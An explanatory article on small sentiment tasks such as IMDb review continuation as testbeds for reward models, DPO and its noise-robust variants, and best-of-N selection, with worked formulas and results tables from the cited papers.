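# Small labelled sentiment tasks as testbeds for reward models and for selection among samples

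## What is a sentiment testbed made of?

A sentiment testbed is a small experiment in which a language model either finishes a film review or marks one as positive or negative, and a program scores the output. Researchers use it to study reward models, which give a text a score that stands for its quality, and selection, which means drawing several outputs from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers of chat assistants apply the same tools to goals such as helpfulness, but people are the final judges of those goals, and asking them is slow and expensive. Positive sentiment is a much narrower goal, which a program can measure imperfectly but with little compute, as often as the experimenter likes.

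### One run, part by part

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a review that begins "Billy Wilder is". A language model continues it four times, and a program scores each continuation. The scores below and the third continuation are illustrative.

| Continuation of "Billy Wilder is" | Probability of being positive | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
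| "a delight to watch." | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| "credited for a few fine spots, including Jack, a troubled driver" | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| "the director of this one." | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| "bad. he was not one for this film" | 0.03 | −3.48 |

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The procedure returns the first continuation because it has the highest score of the four. This is best-of-N with N = 4. Best-of-N draws N samples from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward.

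The prompt is the opening words of a review, which the language model has to continue. Here the reviews come from a dataset collected from the film site IMDb. The reference model is the language model before any optimisation. Amini and colleagues use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with extra training on IMDb reviews, so its continuations already read more or less like reviews.

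The scores come from a sentiment classifier, a separate network that estimates the probability that a text is positive. When an experiment treats this score as the truth, the score is called the ground-truth reward (or "gold" or "oracle" reward). The policy is whatever produces the final output. In the Billy Wilder run, the policy is GPT-2 together with the rule that keeps the best of four, so it differs from the reference model even though GPT-2's weights are unchanged. In other experiments, the policy is a copy of GPT-2 with new weights.

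In this run the classifier scores the outputs directly, without a separate reward model. A reward model is usually trained on preference pairs, each of which holds two outputs for one prompt and a record of which was preferred. Its score is a proxy reward, a learned and imperfect stand-in that the experimenter optimises in place of the ground-truth reward. In many testbeds, the experimenter labels pairs with the classifier, trains a reward model on them, optimises against that model, and uses the classifier again only to grade the result.

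### Reviews and their labels

The text usually comes from the IMDb dataset, which Maas, Daly and colleagues introduced in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). The dataset's Stanford page lists 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus further unlabelled reviews. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, reviews scoring 4 out of 10 or lower are negative and those scoring 7 or higher are positive, the two classes are equal in size, and no film has more than 30 reviews.

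The labelled set excludes reviews with five or six stars. A classifier trained on it has therefore been trained only on opinions from the two ends of the scale, while a language model can also write lukewarm ones. The stars also rate the whole film, regardless of what a given passage of the review says, which is one way the labels can be wrong.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has sentiment labels for phrases rather than whole reviews. To build it, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into their grammatical parts, which gave 215,154 phrases. Annotators read and labelled the phrases, with three judges for each phrase according to *Stanford Sentiment Treebank 5 results collected*, an online list of scores on the corpus. SST-2 is the two-class version, labelled only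 "positive" or "negative". Its texts are single sentences or fragments, much shorter than an IMDb review.

One of the earliest testbeds of this kind used Amazon product reviews. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a sample from a large public collection of these reviews, reduced it to two classes of equal size, and trained a small six-layer network to tell them apart. This classifier then scored a language model's continuations of passages from BookCorpus, a corpus of books. In most IMDb testbeds, by contrast, the classifier's training data and the prompts come from the same dataset, which makes classification easier.

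### Writing a review and labelling one

These datasets support two tasks. In sentiment generation, the language model continues a text, usually the opening of a film review, to make it positive. The classifier then scores the text.

The share of the text that the model writes varies widely. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) includes the task in a benchmark of seven tasks. Its prompts are up to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model adds 48 more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts of only 2 to 8 tokens. *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, the company whose software library many of these experiments use, has the same prompt lengths, and the model writes only 4 to 16 tokens.

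| Experiment | Prompt | Reference model | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 32–64 tokens from a book | GPT-2 with extra training on books | Log odds from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | Up to 64 tokens of an IMDb review | GPT-2 | Score from a classifier trained on labelled text |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2–8 tokens of an IMDb review | GPT-2-large with extra training on IMDb | Probability from a larger, general English sentiment classifier |
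| Hugging Face | 2–8 tokens of an IMDb review | GPT-2 with extra training on IMDb | Raw positive-class score from a classifier trained on IMDb |
| Amini and colleagues | 2–8 tokens of an IMDb review | GPT-2 with extra training on IMDb | Probability from the same classifier as in the tutorial |

The classifier usually scores the prompt and continuation together, as in the tutorial and in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, so part of the score depends on text the policy didn't write. One of the prompts that Amini and colleagues examine begins "Horrible. I see many user comments", and another begins "I thoroughly enjoyed this movie because there". A short cheerful continuation has much more negative sentiment to offset after the first prompt than after the second.

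The scale of the score also matters. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the reward if the reward is the probability itself, but 2.3 if it is the log odds. Best-of-N returns the same text either way, because both scales rank the samples in the same order. A method that maximises average reward may behave quite differently on the two scales, because making an already very positive review more positive still earns reward under log odds but almost none under probability.

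Good writing also takes more than positive sentiment, so Ramamurthy and colleagues pair the sentiment score with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, as a rough check on fluency. They describe their classifier as an automated proxy for human preference, while Rafailov and colleagues call theirs the ground truth. Both are the same kind of program, and the name depends on whether the experiment is about sentiment as people see it or about how well a method maximises a given score.

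Sentiment labelling is the reverse task. The language model receives a finished text and answers with one word, "positive" or "negative". The experimenter can score the answer without a classifier because the dataset already contains the right label, which comes from the reviewer's stars in IMDb and from annotators in SST-2. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. With only two possible answers, the probability of "positive" determines the whole output distribution, and a preference pair can only rank the right word above the wrong one. The policy can therefore raise its score only by shifting probability from one word to the other, while a policy that writes reviews can raise its score in many ways.

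### From scores to preference pairs

Reward models learn from choices, so an experimenter who starts with scores needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing a over b depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

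In the Hugging Face tutorial, the classifier gives "This movie was really good!!" a positive-class score of 2.557 and "this movie was really bad!!" a score of −2.727. If these scores are used as rewards, the gap is 5.284, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a 99.5 per cent probability of choosing the first sentence. A gap of 1 would give 73 per cent, and a gap of 0 would give 50 per cent.

The probability that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount, say ten points, to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a reward's zero point, however many are collected, so experimenters set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescale their reward model so that samples from the reference model have a mean score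 of 0 and a variance of 1.

Simulating choices takes almost no effort once a classifier is available. Rafailov and colleagues drew four completions for each of 25,000 prompts. Four completions make six pairs, so the dataset has 150,000 pairs. In each pair, the preferred text is the one the classifier rates as more likely to be positive. For the Billy Wilder prompt, "a delight to watch." would be preferred in all three of its pairs and "bad. he was not one for this film" in none. The dataset records which text scored higher but not by how much, so a pair with scores of 0.98 and 0.03 is recorded the same way as one with 0.70 and 0.55.

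This simulated labeller is more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the log odds in the table were the rewards, the 0.70 text would beat the 0.55 text about 66 per cent of the time under that model, but the classifier picks it every time. Ziegler and colleagues also assume that their simulated human always selects the continuation with the higher reward. An experimenter who wants labels with some human-like disagreement can instead draw each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability.

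Ziegler and colleagues also offered four continuations at once and recorded only which one was chosen as best. The probability of choosing continuation b is then e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all four, which becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two. They used four because a person who has read the prompt can compare four continuations with little more effort than two, and they kept this format for the simulated task.

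Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices probable. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, the loss is −ln sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)). If the model scores w two points above l, the loss is 0.13. If it scores w two points below l, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the weights strongly toward reversing the order. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues started theirs from GPT-2-large, went through the pairs three times and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs.

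When the labels are perfectly consistent, the reward model can learn to order every training pair correctly. After that, widening the gap between the two scores in each pair still lowers the loss, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops.

### Keeping the policy near the reference model

The last ingredient is a measure of change. KL divergence states, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the reference model's. With π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and ρ(y) for the reference model's probability,

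KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/ρ(y)), summed over all outputs y.

Suppose only two outputs exist, a positive review and a negative one. The reference model writes each half the time, and the policy writes the positive one 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the policy always wrote the positive review, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.51 nats.

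There are far too many possible continuations to sum over, so experimenters estimate the divergence by sampling from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio. If half of the reference model's continuations are positive, discarding the negative half produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The values in actual runs are much larger. Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats in one set of simulated runs, and the Hugging Face tutorial sets a target of 6. At 8 nats, the policy gives its own outputs, on a geometric average, about 3,000 times the probability that the reference model gives them. A target of 8 therefore leaves the policy much room to narrow down which positive reviews it writes.

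All of these parts fit together in the standard pipeline, which Ziegler and colleagues laid out and which Rafailov and colleagues describe in three phases:

1. Fine-tune a language model on text of the right kind, such as IMDb reviews. The result is the reference model.
2. Sample several outputs per prompt from it, label them as preference pairs, and fit a reward model to the pairs.
3. Train a copy of the reference model to earn a high reward without moving too far away.

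The third phase maximises the average of r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where x is the prompt and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model ρ. At the tutorial's starting value of β = 0.2, a continuation that is ten times as probable as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.46, so a raw reward of 2.5 falls to about 2.04. The optimiser is usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of the better ones in small steps.

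Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, and it keeps the policy among texts on which the reward model's scores are still valid. In the sentiment task, it is also the only thing that keeps the policy's sentences coherent and on the subject, because the classifier measures only sentiment. Runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments the researchers adjust β at each step, raising it by up to 2 per cent when the divergence is above the target and lowering it by up to 2 per cent when it is below.

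Experimenters change this pipeline in different places. The tutorial skips the second phase and trains directly on the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes return to the second phase during training, collecting new comparisons from the changed policy and refitting the reward model. Best-of-N replaces the third phase with selection and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. In a sentiment generation testbed, the experimenter can grade any of these variants the same way, by sampling new outputs from the policy, scoring them with the classifier, and recording the average reward alongside the KL divergence.

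## Why study reward models on a task whose answers are already known?

Researchers train reward models on sentiment tasks, where a classifier can already judge whether a film review is positive, because they can use the classifier to check what the reward model has learned. When people are the judges and the policy performs badly, the experimenter can't easily tell whether the reward model learned the wrong thing, the optimiser failed to maximise the learned reward, or the judges disagreed. In a sentiment testbed, the experimenter can replace the learned reward with the true one and see how much of the problem disappears.

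Labels for these tasks cost almost nothing and small models are enough, so an experimenter can easily repeat a run with new random seeds. The experimenter can also corrupt a known share of the labels.

### A classifier in place of the human labeller

The design goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted to train language models on human judgments and first asked how many judgments the method would need. They used their Amazon-review classifier as a mock labeller and trained a reward model on its choices, but not its scores. They then trained the policy on the reward model with PPO. For comparison, they also trained policies directly on the classifier's score.

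These runs used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a target of 8 nats of KL divergence, with five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the mock labeller, the policy scored nearly as well as with direct access to the true reward. Direct access takes far more labels, because it means scoring every one of the roughly two million continuations PPO trained on. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the true one.

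Knowing the reward also let Ziegler and colleagues check the optimiser. For a given penalty β, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), where ρ is the reference model and r the reward.

They estimated this policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). With β = 1, a continuation with log odds of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with log odds of 0. After two million continuations, PPO was still well short of the estimated optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. Without a known reward, an experimenter could easily have blamed the reward model for that shortfall. The check works only at moderate divergences from the reference model. At larger divergences, the continuations that contribute most to the estimate are so rare among the reference model's samples that it takes too many draws.

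The repeated seeds matter because training runs vary considerably. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars out of their experiments with human labellers because they had no estimate of the variation between runs, which they considered the largest source of error. Repeating these runs was expensive, so they also warned that an apparent advantage from collecting labels during training rather than beforehand might be mostly noise.

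The cheap labels are unrealistically consistent, which limits their advantage. When the researchers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time. The figure of 20,000 to 60,000 queries therefore shows that the pipeline can recover a consistent rule from choices, but it doesn't predict how many human labels a similar task would need. With human labels, going from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain.

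Later researchers kept the design but mostly replaced the book passages with film reviews. Ramamurthy and colleagues included the IMDb version in a benchmark in 2022, and Rafailov and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare direct preference optimisation (DPO) with PPO. In 2024 two groups used it to study wrong labels. By 2025 Amini and colleagues had used it to imitate best-of-N, and another group had run it on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Several 2026 studies of wrong labels test their methods on chat and safety data instead.

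### What comparisons leave undetermined

Bradley-Terry training recovers differences between rewards. If labellers choose text a over text b 88 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With enough such choices, an experimenter can reconstruct every gap between the outputs for one prompt. If a mock labeller always makes the same choice between two texts, the experimenter can recover only the order of the rewards.

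Even if we know the exact differences between rewards for the same prompt, we can't determine their zero point, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves the differences unchanged, and that constant can vary by prompt. The scores below are illustrative.

| Opening of the review | True log odds of three continuations | A learned reward that fits every comparison |
|---|---|---|
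| "Horrible. I see many user comments" | −3, −2, −1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| "I thoroughly enjoyed this movie because there" | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

The best continuations of the first and second openings both have a learned reward of 2, but their probabilities of being positive are 27 and 95 per cent respectively.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy, so the difference is harmless in the standard pipeline. In the formula for that policy, the added constant multiplies the weight of every output for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled into probabilities that sum to 1. Best-of-N is also unaffected because it only compares outputs for the same prompt.

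The missing constant matters when a system has to decide whether its best output is good enough to show. A rule that accepts anything with a learned score above 1.5 would accept the best continuation in both rows of the table. In practice, a single network scores all prompts, so its scores for different prompts are somewhat related, but the training loss doesn't measure that relation.

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) sets the constant by giving a reward of zero to the text that the reference model produces when it always takes the most probable next token. A positive score then means "better than the default continuation", which may be a bad review. Setting zero to mean "acceptable" requires other information, such as an absolute rating or a "reject all" option for the labeller. However, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores,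 and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in their synthetic tests. A sentiment classifier can supply either kind of label, so an experimenter can measure how much information is lost by using only comparisons.

### The price of learning from preferences

Bobbili and colleagues ran such a comparison among methods that leave the language model's weights unchanged and use a second, trained model to adjust the probability of each next token. One method, Q#, learns from the true reward. Q#-HF uses the same procedure with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Their own method, PITA, learns directly from the preferences, without a separate reward model.

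TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued the first 60 tokens of an IMDb review with up to 60 more, and a classifier trained on IMDb scored the whole text. The reward was the classifier's raw score for the positive class, which usually lies between −3 and +3. In each preference pair, the text with the higher score was the preferred one.

| Method | What it learns from | Mean score on 5,000 prompts | Gain over the reference model | KL divergence |
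|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | −0.52 | – | – |
| Q# | True reward | 0.22 | 0.74 | 7.51 |
| PITA | Preferences | 0.01 | 0.53 | 7.27 |
| Q#-HF | Reward model fitted to preferences | −0.44 | 0.08 | 5.22 |

PITA achieved about 70 per cent of the gain that the true reward made possible, and Q#-HF, which uses a learned reward model, achieved about 10 per cent. Q# and Q#-HF differ mainly in where the reward comes from, so the reward model is the likely cause of the shortfall, and Bobbili and colleagues conclude that it learned poorly. However, Q#-HF also moved less far from the reference model, and it might have gained more if it had moved further. The table gives one figure per method, with no repeated training runs, although one reason for using the task is that repeating runs takes little compute.

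In the mock-labeller experiment, learning the reward from choices had barely reduced performance. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different networks, optimisers and amounts of data. Bobbili and colleagues suggest that their reward model needed many more preference pairs, and their results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fit that explanation. The language model solved 69 per cent of the problems unaided, 78 per cent with Q# and 67 per cent with Q#-HF. With Q#-HF, it solved only 50 per cent after a single round of training in which the reward model had half as much data.

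### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Every human-labelled dataset contains mistakes, but nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. In a testbed, the experimenter can start from correct labels and reverse a chosen share of them. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with IMDb reviews. They had GPT-2-large write four continuations for each 20-token opening, labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier, and dropped every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. That left 12,000 pairs, of which they used 10,000 for training. They then reversed each label with 40 per cent probability.

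The experiment tested a correction to DPO. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces the reward with β times the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model. Suppose L is the loss for the correct order of a pair and L′ is the loss for the reversed order. If 40 per cent of labels are wrong, ordinary DPO minimises 0.6L + 0.4L′ on average. The correct order still has more weight, but the training signal is weak.

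An earlier remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes some of the opposite loss into every pair to keep the policy from becoming too confident. With a mixing rate of 40 per cent, a correctly labelled pair contributes 0.6L + 0.4L′ and a wrongly labelled one 0.6L′ + 0.4L, where L is the loss for the correct order and L′ the loss for the reverse. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, the average over all pairs is 0.52L + 0.48L′, which barely favours the correct order.

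The robust version, rDPO, subtracts the opposite loss. If ε is the share of wrong labels, the loss for each pair is

((1 − ε) · loss for the recorded order − ε · loss for the reverse order) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.4, a correct label contributes 3L − 2L′ and a wrong one contributes 3L′ − 2L. With 60% of labels correct and 40% wrong, the average is exactly L, the loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same correction to the reward model in the PPO pipeline. The scores below are average probabilities of positive sentiment.

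| Training method | Clean labels | 40 per cent of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | – | 0.83 |
| rDPO | – | 0.99 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| PPO, conservative reward model | – | 0.87 |
| PPO, robust reward model | – | 0.94 |

According to the rDPO paper's analysis, the correction requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10 per cent noise and 25 times at 40 per cent. It also requires a value for ε, which in a real dataset has to come from tuning. With the same 10,000 pairs, rDPO matched clean training, which suggests that this task needs very few pairs.

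Under noise, ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so a gap as small as 0.05 between two methods in the table may not mean that one is better. The study gives standard deviations, but they measure the spread among generated reviews, not among training runs. For DPO's final 0.88 the standard deviation is 0.32, about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Nearly all the reviews must therefore have scored close to 1 or close to 0, and about one in eight were negative.

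Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, repeated the test on IMDb with other noise levels. Reversing 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs slowed DPO's progress over one pass through the data. At 40 per cent the reward was much lower, and reducing β didn't restore it. A smaller β did help when the reference model had been trained on poor text, because it let the policy move further from that model. Their remedy for wrong labels, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose recorded order is improbable under the current policy, and it needs no estimate of ε.

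How well these remedies work depends on the kind of mistake. The testbed flips labels at random, and Chowdhury and colleagues' version contains no near-ties, the pairs people would be most likely to get wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect good results under such conditions, because even standard methods can tolerate many wrong labels when the data are well separated. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single error rate with one that depends on the pair. Some one-sided errors are manageable. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that errors favouring one position in the pair are equivalent to errors at a single average rate.

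Errors that correlate with a feature of the text do more damage than errors that don't. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests the trained model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and measures how often it ranks a pair correctly.

| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, depending on length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, depending on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
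| 10 per cent | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20 per cent | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40 per cent | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10 per cent of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point. Flipping the same number according to length brought it close to guessing. Dr. DPO's accuracy held up at first and then fell below 50 per cent, perhaps because a policy that has learned the length rule starts to give less weight to the correct labels that contradict it. An attacker could choose the flips even more carefully. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the pairs for which a reversed label could change training the most.

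rDPO's complete recovery on IMDb has not been repeated on harder data, even with random flips. In *ROPO* (2024), where GPT-4 judged the outputs of 7-billion-parameter models, rDPO's win rate fell by about 4 points on one dataset and 10 on another when 40 per cent of labels were wrong. On safety data in *CompassDPO* (2026), rDPO and cDPO slowed the decline, but performance still fell noticeably at higher noise levels. Newer corrections have since outperformed both. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), the paper's own method did better than ROPO's, its closest rival, at every flip rate from 5 to 30 per cent.

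### When a perfectly accurate reward model trains slowly

All of these experiments treat a more accurate reward model as a better one, where accuracy is the share of output pairs that the model puts in the right order. This assumption is safe for best-of-N, because a reward model that orders every pair correctly picks the same sample as the true reward, so no other reward model can do better. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a more accurate reward model isn't always better for reinforcement learning.

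Suppose a reward model gives an incoherent string −1, a dull review 0 and a warm review 0.01. The order is right, so best-of-N returns the warm review whenever it is among the samples. Reinforcement learning, however, changes an output's probability in proportion to the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. If the policy writes the two reviews equally often and almost never writes the incoherent string, each review's reward is 0.005 from the average. If the dull review scored 0 and the warm review 1, that difference would be 0.5 and the update would be a hundred times larger.

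Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between an output's reward and the mean reward, over outputs sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per output, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders almost every pair can be fast if it gives a single good output a much higher reward than all the others.

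Multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises their variance but may not solve the problem, because a training run estimates the direction of improvement from a limited number of samples, and multiplication enlarges the errors in that estimate too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern.

They tested the theory on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts for chat models, and used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. From it they made a second, perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the gaps between scores while keeping their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, and they ran each training setup three times. One of the ordinary models ordered only 66 per cent of the policy's own output pairs correctly, but its scores had a variance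 of 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the compressed model and 0.26 for the ground truth. Training with the compressed model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward worked better than training with the ground truth.

The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance also isn't enough by itself. In a further test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was so inaccurate that its fast gains in proxy reward didn't carry over to the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, although these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

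Reward variance may also explain why the policy sometimes trained faster on the learned reward than on the true one early in the mock-labeller experiment, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't test this. On sentiment tasks, low variance should usually slow training only in the later stages. If half of the reference model's reviews are positive and the classifier is confident about all of them, a reward equal to the probability has a variance near 0.25, the maximum for a reward between 0 and 1. Once 99 per cent of the reviews score close to 1, the variance is about 0.01. To study training that is slow from the start, an experimenter would have to lower the variance deliberately, for instance by compressing the classifier's scores in the same way.

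## How do selection methods choose among samples, and how well do they work on sentiment?

Best-of-N draws its samples independently and scores each one only after it is finished. The experimenter only has to choose N. A larger N raises the expected reward, moves the output distribution further from the reference model and uses more compute. If no two samples can have the same score, we can calculate before drawing any samples how high the winner will rank and how far the distribution will move.

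### The rank of the winner

Call a continuation's quantile the share of the reference model's continuations of that prompt that score lower. If the reward is continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantile of a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all N samples are below u, which has probability u^N. The winner's quantile therefore has density N·u^(N−1), and its mean is

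∫ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1), integrating from 0 to 1.

On average, the winner of best-of-4 outranks 80 per cent of the reference model's continuations. This is also the probability that the winner beats one fresh sample, because each of the five independent samples is equally likely to be the best. In general, a fresh sample beats the winner of best-of-N with probability 1/(N+1).

The KL divergence follows from the same density. At quantile u, best-of-N is N·u^(N−1) times as likely to return a text as the reference model is to write it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

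KL = ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of ln u under the winner's density is −1/N.

| N | Winner's expected quantile | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 |

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence and halves the share of continuations that would score higher than the selected one. Reaching the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their trained policies would take about 8,100 samples per prompt.

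A continuation with a high quantile isn't necessarily positive, because the quantile only compares it with other continuations of the same prompt. One prompt that Amini and colleagues examined opens negatively, and the scores of its continuations are bunched at the negative end. If only 1 in 100 continuations of such a prompt is positive, best-of-4 returns a positive one about 4 per cent of the time.

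### When scores tie

Now suppose the reward has only two values, 1 for a positive continuation and 0 for a negative one, and that 40 per cent of the reference model's continuations are positive. If several samples share the top score, the program picks one of them at random. Best-of-4 fails only if all four samples are negative, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so it returns a positive continuation 87.0 per cent of the time. (This takes the classifier's verdicts as correct. Negative texts that it accepts by mistake can make a larger N harmful.)

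Selection changes the shares of positive and negative texts but not the relative probabilities of texts within each group. The divergence therefore depends only on the two shares:

KL = 0.8704 · ln(0.8704/0.4) + 0.1296 · ln(0.1296/0.6) = 0.677 − 0.199 = 0.478 nats.

The expression for continuous rewards gives 0.636 nats, a third more, and the gap widens as N grows.

| N | Positive outputs | True KL divergence | ln N − (N − 1)/N |
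|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 0.117 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 0.478 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 98.3% | 0.824 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 99.97% | 0.914 | 1.835 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 0.916 | 3.174 |

The true divergence levels off at −ln 0.4 = 0.916 nats, where best-of-N has discarded all the negative continuations and the remaining positive ones all receive the same reward. The expression keeps rising because it assumes that every extra sample allows a finer distinction between continuations.

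*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the KL divergence for any N and any prompt, and so also for an average over prompts. We can see why by attaching a random number to every sample and using the higher number to break ties. Pairs of text and number never tie, so the expression gives their divergence exactly. The program then returns only the text, and dropping part of an outcome can never increase the KL divergence.

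Two samples can also tie because they are the same text. Ties are rare among continuations of a dozen or more tokens, because any particular text is very improbable and the classifier's scores have many decimal places, so the expression is nearly exact at moderate N. It fails badly when an experimenter rounds the score to "positive" or "negative", and also in sentiment labelling, which has only two possible outputs. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, is a common alternative selection method for labelling.

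Rounding can be useful. In the example, best-of-64 on rounded scores gives almost only positive reviews at a divergence of 0.92 nats. With unrounded scores, the divergence would be close to 3.17 nats, and most of the difference would come from choices such as picking a review with probability 0.998 over one with 0.99. Whether the extra divergence is justified depends on whether the experimenter wants the most positive reviews possible or just positive ones.

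Amini and colleagues use these formulas in their IMDb experiment. They plot best-of-N at the upper bound on its divergence and calculate its win rate over the reference model as N/(N+1). Their best-of-N curve of win rate against divergence therefore contains no measurements and would look the same for any reward without ties. Their average rewards do come from scored reviews, and best-of-N had the best trade-off between average reward and divergence of the methods they tried. The upper bound can only make best-of-N look worse in that comparison.

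### Why only the ranking matters

Amini and colleagues also derive the probability that best-of-N returns a particular text y, assuming that no two different texts have the same reward. Let ρ(y) be the text's probability under the reference model and F(y) the probability that a random sample scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y if at least one sample is y and all the others score lower. Summing over the number i of copies of y gives

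P(best-of-N returns y) = Σ (N choose i) · F(y)^(N−i) · ρ(y)^i, for i from 1 to N.

This sum equals (F(y) + ρ(y))^N − F(y)^N, the probability that no sample scores higher than y minus the probability that all samples score lower. Suppose a text has probability 0.1 and outranks 80 per cent of the samples. Best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.25. If the same text ranked last, best-of-4 would return it only when all four samples were copies of it, which has probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

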